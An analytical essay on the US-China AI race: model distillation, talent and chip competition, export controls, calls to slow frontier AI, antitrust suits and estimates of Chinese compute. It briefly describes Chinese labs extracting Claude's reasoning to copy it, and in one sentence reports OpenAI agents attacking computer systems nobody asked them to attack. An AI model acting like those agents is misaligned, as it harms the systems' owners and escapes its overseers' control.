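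American AI companies are not in a strong position to complain about copying, since they trained their own models on other people's writing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In its report on Anthropic's accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts and stolen credit cards is plainly wrong, but learning from a model's answers is less clearly so. Anthropic has asked Congress to state in law that these campaigns are illegal, which suggests its lawyers are not sure they already are.

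### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to show customers less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it hid the model's full reasoning and showed only a summary and the answer. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons, though Amodei, in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calls hiding the reasoning a choice about the user interface.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the thinking that might have produced them, while Moonshot tried to piece together Claude's hidden reasoning from what it could see. Anthropic now looks for such requests, checks some users' identities more carefully, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. This last measure may also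 make the answers less useful to paying customers.

Any AI company would want to stop this copying, whether or not it believed in a race to AGI. More unusually, American rivals cooperate to stop it. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, although it had cut OpenAI off from Claude only the summer before. In models of sabotage with several contestants, each rival prefers to leave obstruction to the others. The American companies may share information anyway because it takes little effort.

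### Talent, money and compute

A company that hires a rival's researchers strengthens itself and weakens the rival. In the contest where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, a follower with 40 units of effort against a leader's 60 has a 40 percent chance. Adding ten units from elsewhere raises that to 45.5 percent, while hiring the ten away from the leader raises it to 50 percent, because the leader also falls to 50 units.

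Meta tried to hire its rivals' staff in the summer of 2025, after its own models had fallen behind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. It also paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. Google and OpenAI then reduced their business with Scale, probably because they did not want Meta to learn what they were training their models to do. Meta needed talent and would have wanted these people anyway, but the purchase also deprived its rivals of a supplier.

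Google DeepMind has used noncompete agreements to keep its researchers from joining rivals, and in Britain it has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. When a lead lasts less than a year, most of what such a researcher knows is out of date by the time a competitor can use it. Californian law voids such agreements, so companies around San Francisco have to rely on pay to keep their researchers.

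OpenAI has also tried to limit its rivals' access to money. While raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, it reportedly asked investors not to back five named competitors, including Anthropic, Musk's company xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist had just founded. Altman later described a narrower condition, under which investors who took an active stake in a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. That is a common precaution, but asking investors not to fund named rivals goes further. The request did not work for long. By February 2026, at least a dozen of OpenAI's investors had reportedly put money into Anthropic too.

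It is particularly hard to tell whether a company is buying compute to grow or to obstruct its rivals. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which press reports put at about 40 percent of world production. Memory prices rose sharply in the following months, making computers more expensive for OpenAI as well as its competitors. No public evidence shows that OpenAI wanted the memory for anything except its own data centres.

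Rivals also sell one another computing power. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and owns part of the company. In 2026 Anthropic made a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok, a competitor of Claude. A company that expected the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance would be foolish to rent chips to a rival, so either these companies do not expect that or they need the income more than they fear the result.

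OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is the clearest case of a company bargaining over who would build AGI. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early computing, but until October 2025 their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The original terms also gave Microsoft no right to use any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft presumably accepted these limits because it wanted OpenAI's existing models and thought AGI was a long way off. It negotiated both limits away once AGI seemed closer.

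A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it held OpenAI back by making the company rely on Microsoft's cloud alone. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California threw out their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

### A rival founded to stop a rival

OpenAI was founded to keep Google from developing AI first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. A few months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what its leaders would do if they won. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

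The same fear soon divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each of them left partly because they distrusted whoever was leading the race, though they also had other reasons.

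A race between two laboratories thus became a race among several, partly because people wanted to make it safer. A new company competes with the leader for researchers, chips and investors, and gives the leader a reason to hurry, though it does not directly slow the leader's research. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, even when nobody wants one. The emails are unusually good evidence of motive because their writers did not expect the public to read them. They show that a leader's promise to be careful may persuade few potential competitors.

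### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Companies can also ask the government to hold a rival back, and Anthropic has made the most developed case for doing so. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses and pull ahead in everything. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

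This argument is openly about who should get powerful AI first. In a footnote, Amodei says the aim is to prevent military dominance, not to keep AI's scientific and medical benefits from China. But the same chips can train military models and run medical research, so limiting chips reduces both.

In December 2025, Anthropic's Chhabra asked the Senate to help the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan had used that phrase in his speech before the first chip controls, and Chhabra had worked for him at the White House. Chhabra urged the government to block sales of the H200 chip to China. Within a week Trump decided to allow them, so Anthropic's influence over this policy has limits.

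By May 2026, the argument for keeping a lead was partly about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the US government stops smuggling, foreign chip rental and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does nothing, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that companies in such a close race would release models without proper checks, and that governments would be afraid to regulate them. Armstrong's model supports this, though in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a small lead can be more dangerous than none.

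In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the leaders themselves to slow down. He had thought this pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because progress had become much faster since the summer, as AI took over more AI research, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent them on making models safe.

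*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while China keeps its pace, China catches up in 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work, equal to their original lead. To gain one or two years, they would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hoped export controls would produce by 2028. With their current lead of six to ten months, they would need either tighter controls or an agreement with China to gain that much time.

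But Anthropic's account of distillation suggests the limit is less strict. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they will slow down when there is less to copy. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying. If the Americans then halve their speed, China's falls by a quarter. China needs 32 months to catch up, and the Americans gain 16 months for safety work instead of eight. Nobody knows the true share, but a government that believes the accusations about distillation should also believe it could slow down by more than its lead.

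Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a complete stop and wants to hold "the line on export controls" while talking to China about safety. He says a careful company has more influence over the others if it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is a difficulty for Anthropic because its strong models give its competitors a reason to move faster.

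### Who gains from the argument

Nvidia opposes much of this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called chip controls a failure because he thinks they speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. He has also said that they cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips from 95 percent to nothing. When Anthropic described chip smuggling in 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Large-scale smuggling therefore seems to be real, though Huang could still be right that the controls help China's chip industry.

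The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that the country that innovates and spreads its technology fastest will win the AI race. Anthropic agrees that adoption matters and wants more exports of American AI, but not to China.

Both companies' arguments suit their business, since chip controls take customers from Nvidia and weaken Anthropic's competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". According to Karpf, Anthropic is winning the race, and the leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. An opinion article in The Daily Wire had already accused Anthropic of using national security to protect its market position.

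The charge that Anthropic seeks rules to hold back its rivals fits some of its requests better than others. Requiring tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out would cost it little and its rivals more. Speed limits would be a larger sacrifice, because the leader would reach them first. Anthropic has also already lost sales because of the rule on Chinese ownership. A rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good one. A more useful question is whether Anthropic would use a wider lead for safety work, and it could best show this by delaying a valuable model before any law required it to.

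Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei writes that China could use AI-controlled drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies, much as Ding and Dafoe do, that somebody would still have to build the drones, and adds that a lead might disappear with the next release. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would reliably obey the Chinese government.

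The objection is strong for drones but weaker for hacking, which needs no factories. Anthropic gives the example of its model Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws before anyone fixed them. A country with a lead of a few months could do serious harm this way, but the example doesn't show how such a lead would give anyone control of the world.

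Bauschard also warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time, and act while it still could. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which also needs China to cooperate.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's September essay the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California federal court. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

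American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, but it does not require any company to work as fast as it can. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself. They object to the companies slowing down together. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked for government support for a global effort.

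The employees saw that pressure as the reason for an agreement, as in a trust dilemma. The plaintiffs think the same pressure makes companies improve their products and take responsibility for them. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decide how safe it is through private deals. Both sides claim to be protecting the public from dangerous AI.

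The plaintiffs first have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives praising an idea in public is weaker evidence than a signed contract or a secret meeting, and none of them promised a particular speed. If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, a good motive may not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group of competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

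Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Starting without either is safe enough if each company only improves its own precautions, but riskier if the companies agree on how fast to develop new models.

The companies face less legal risk when they lobby, because American law protects joint requests to the government, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to those. An AI company may therefore ask Washington to slow every laboratory in the country, or to keep chips from laboratories in China, but it takes a legal risk if it arranges a slowdown directly with its competitors. Washington has so far been much more willing to restrict China's access to chips than to slow American laboratories. Trump rejected the calls for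 regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

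## Whether denial has slowed the rivals

Chinese AI models are still only months behind American ones after four years of chip controls. This does not prove the controls failed, because nobody knows how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips. Washington also kept changing the rules, and Chinese companies found ways around them, so there is no period of strict denial to study.

Chinese companies also have less money. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project makes a rare attempt to separate the effect of having less money from the effect of the controls. It tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies 60 percent more than it would without the controls, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies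 did. On these figures, and assuming both sides would have paid the same price without the controls, Chinese companies got less than a sixth as much compute as American companies, instead of about a quarter.

A buyer whose compute doubles every year would fall about eight months behind if prices rose by 60 percent. Good engineering or copying can make up for part of this lag in compute. The lag could also be longer, since Chinese companies may have spent less when the chips they wanted were not for sale.

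Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing power. It suggests the controls gave Chinese owners another reason to hide their machines, particularly those with smuggled chips.

### Counting China's chips

Researchers add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. By this measure, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally equal about 224,000 H100s.

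ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from four sources, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | Likely range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
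| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Just over half of the total came from smuggling and foreign rentals, which the controls had failed to stop or did not cover.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so the agreement could be partly luck. A reader suggested another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

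H100 equivalents can understate or overstate a chip's usefulness. The H20 has so much fast memory that it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, while Huawei's chips may perform below their specifications in practice. ChinaTalk also does not subtract burned-out chips from its count.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

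Epoch made the estimate in two ways and combined them. The first began with chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may not have gone to China, so Epoch discounted the alleged total, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their typical sales, and gave about 700,000.

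Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled depend heavily on the share that investigators detect. If they have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent but a million at 10 percent. Epoch considers any detection rate in that range plausible, with 25 percent as its central guess.

Customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. Customs figures often disagree because China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sent them. The figures also include ordinary servers. But the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade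 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is hard to explain unless many contained AI chips.

The 2026 customs figures suggest that this route is still open, although some accounts say an American crackdown closed it in late 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also suggests that it stayed open. It uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace routes that were still active in September, including purchases by universities.

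### Rented chips

Foreign rentals may be China's largest source of compute, and they are the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimates their share at 36 percent, and the Wall Street Journal at up to a quarter. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much compute China makes and buys, but not of how much it rents. Cloud companies could supply the figure, but the four main American ones would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese companies. The US government seems to have known little more, since an American agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

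Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China, and that this compute was vital for training Kimi K3. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, so their distance from Beijing matters little.

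### The compute gap today and in 2030

Epoch's import data show that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a gap of about 7 to 1. These figures count chips by location, so China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rentals increase China's total as much as ChinaTalk estimates, the gap is less than 5 to 1.

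Rhodium Group's scenarios count rented chips as part of China's compute. Under the transactional policy, which keeps American cloud companies open to Chinese customers, America's compute advantage over China peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. Under the strict policy, the advantage is 12 times in 2027 and 17 or 5 times by 2030. Rhodium thinks either policy would need a crackdown on smuggling and unregulated rentals to make sense.

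The table shows how much compute Chinese companies would have under each policy for every 100 units in the United States, based on Rhodium's ratios.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| Strict | 8 | 6 | 20 |

Strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units by 2030, whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. Fast growth adds about that many under either policy, so Chinese factories could replace nearly everything that enforcement removes. By 2027 they would have had much less time to expand.

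Domestic production matters most under strict enforcement because Chinese companies then have few other sources of new chips. Fast growth in domestic production more than triples their compute in 2030, but increases it by two-thirds if they can also rent from American companies.

### Why Chinese factories cannot expand quickly

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce.

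The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The stockpile helps explain why an export control can take years to have its full effect.

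As China produces more memory, its weaker processors become a bigger problem than memory supply. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, and Nvidia plans one for 2028.

CFR, which also published Segal's overview, reaches a similar conclusion. Even assuming that Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, it expects the computing power Huawei produces to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It agrees that memory limits production, but puts the Chinese memory maker CXMT only one product cycle behind its Korean rival SK Hynix. CXMT would still have to make the new memory in very large quantities, which is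 harder than producing it at all.

Huawei is still far behind in building large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's largest known AI site, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### What Chinese companies expect

Some effects of the November 2026 rule on foreign rentals appeared within weeks. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia compute in Indonesia, according to Parekh's summary. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Southeast Asia they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

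The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. Suppose each new model is three months behind the Americans when it comes out, and the Americans improve steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. Releasing every 12 months would raise the average lag to nine months and the peak to 15. Other Chinese companies could fill the gaps by releasing models at different times, though many of them face the same restrictions.

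Researchers at DeepSeek reached a similar figure for a different reason. In internal discussions in October, they estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from three to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, links the forecast to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation, but in Parekh's account the researchers were considering what would happen if distillation became impossible. They also made the estimate before the rental rule came out. If Chinese companies lose both rentals and distillation, nine months could be too low.

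More efficient methods could reduce the damage from being denied chips. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, describes how Chinese laboratories have kept closing in on their rivals with less compute, and says analysts do not think distillation is the only explanation. Engineers with few chips have a strong reason to avoid waste. But Chinese laboratories publish much of their work, so American companies can learn the same methods and use them on many more chips.

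### What studies of companies and patents show

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research on 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is better evidence of effort than of success, because a company cut off from a supplier has to spend money developing what it used to buy. Research on chip companies also provides little evidence of how fast AI laboratories can train new models.

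*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields affected by American technology restrictions with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to those in unaffected fields. Chinese applicants filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because they had less hope of selling to Americans, but their applications at home did not fall significantly. The restrictions seem to have reduced the flow of American technology into China without clearly slowing Chinese invention.

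China's dependence on American science had been shrinking for years before the chip controls began in October 2022. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces Chinese patents to the research behind them. China produced 1 percent of that research in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, and it overtook the United States in 2021. Because the trend was already under way, a rise in Chinese self-reliance since the controls began is not enough to show that they backfired.

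Timing is a problem for studies of AI software too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often developers copied projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after four American policy changes. It compares projects involving language models with other projects. But ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls and made language models far more popular everywhere, so the comparison cannot easily separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the controls.

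The controls have also been expensive for American suppliers. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after the government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. That figure reflects investors' expectations and includes the effect of controls from before 2022. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing Chinese sales would reduce chipmakers' revenue, research and jobs. If a company with $100 billion in revenue makes a fifth of its sales in China and spends 20 percent of its revenue on research, losing those sales would cut its research budget by $4 billion.

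Nvidia loses less from the controls if other customers want the same chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that AI chip production cannot keep up with demand, so Nvidia can probably sell other customers much of what China does not buy. If the shortage ended, the controls would cost Nvidia more and leave it less money for research.

### Late damage and faster self-reliance

Supporters say the controls take time to work but then do serious damage. Critics say the controls push China to build its own industry. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but also give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

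The critics are right that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had a 90 percent share of China's AI compute before the controls, and it later found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, at least on paper. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief goes further and describes a Chinese innovation system "totally independent of Western influence". That was an exaggeration in 2025, when Huawei's leading AI chip contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

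Selling China more chips is also unlikely to slow its drive for independence. IFP, another Washington think tank, expects H200 exports to add to China's compute while doing little to delay its own chip industry. Beijing has refused most of the H200s it could have bought, which supports this view. IFP also estimates that Chinese companies could use H200s to match the best American training clusters at 50 percent extra cost, so the sales could quickly reduce the American advantage.

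Refusing to sell AI chips to China creates demand for Huawei's, while refusing to sell lithography machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. A government that blocked only AI chips would help its rival's chipmakers much more than one that also blocked the machines and memory.

By Rhodium's figures, strict controls could speed up China's self-reliance and still leave it with less compute, so the critics need to prove more than the speedup. If China's chip production would otherwise grow slowly, and strict enforcement moved it halfway to fast growth, Chinese companies would have about 13 units of compute in 2030 for every 100 in the United States, compared with 20 under the transactional policy. The American advantage would be nearly 8 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

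From 2022 to 2025, Chinese companies could smuggle or rent many of the chips they could not legally buy, so American export controls probably delayed them by months rather than years. If the United States enforces its rules, the controls should slow them most from 2026 until about 2029, as stockpiles run out and renting chips becomes harder. China's self-reliance would matter more from about 2030, when its factories might make enough memory and better processors. By then, the United States would be unable to restrict some of the industry China had built in response to the controls.

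### What data from 2027 could settle

The rental rule gives researchers a better test than the controls of 2022 did, because some Chinese companies depend heavily on foreign data centres while others have more chips at home. If the first group's release schedules and scores on private tests worsen more than the second group's during 2027, the rule is probably responsible. Researchers would need to account for how much each company relied on distillation, since American laboratories began policing it more aggressively two months before the rule took effect.

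Customs records will help show whether smuggling has replaced rentals. If China keeps recording imports of expensive servers from Malaysia, worth billions of dollars, that Malaysia does not record as exports, Chinese companies have probably lost less compute than the rule suggests. Licence decisions and better reporting by cloud companies would narrow the estimates of how much compute Chinese companies still rent.

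Huawei's chip output and the models its chips can train will help show how self-reliant China has become. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese hardware would be stronger evidence, especially if other companies could repeat it. If Huawei also kept its output above 4 percent of Nvidia's without foreign memory, Epoch's forecast would be too pessimistic and Rhodium's fast path for Chinese chips would look more likely.
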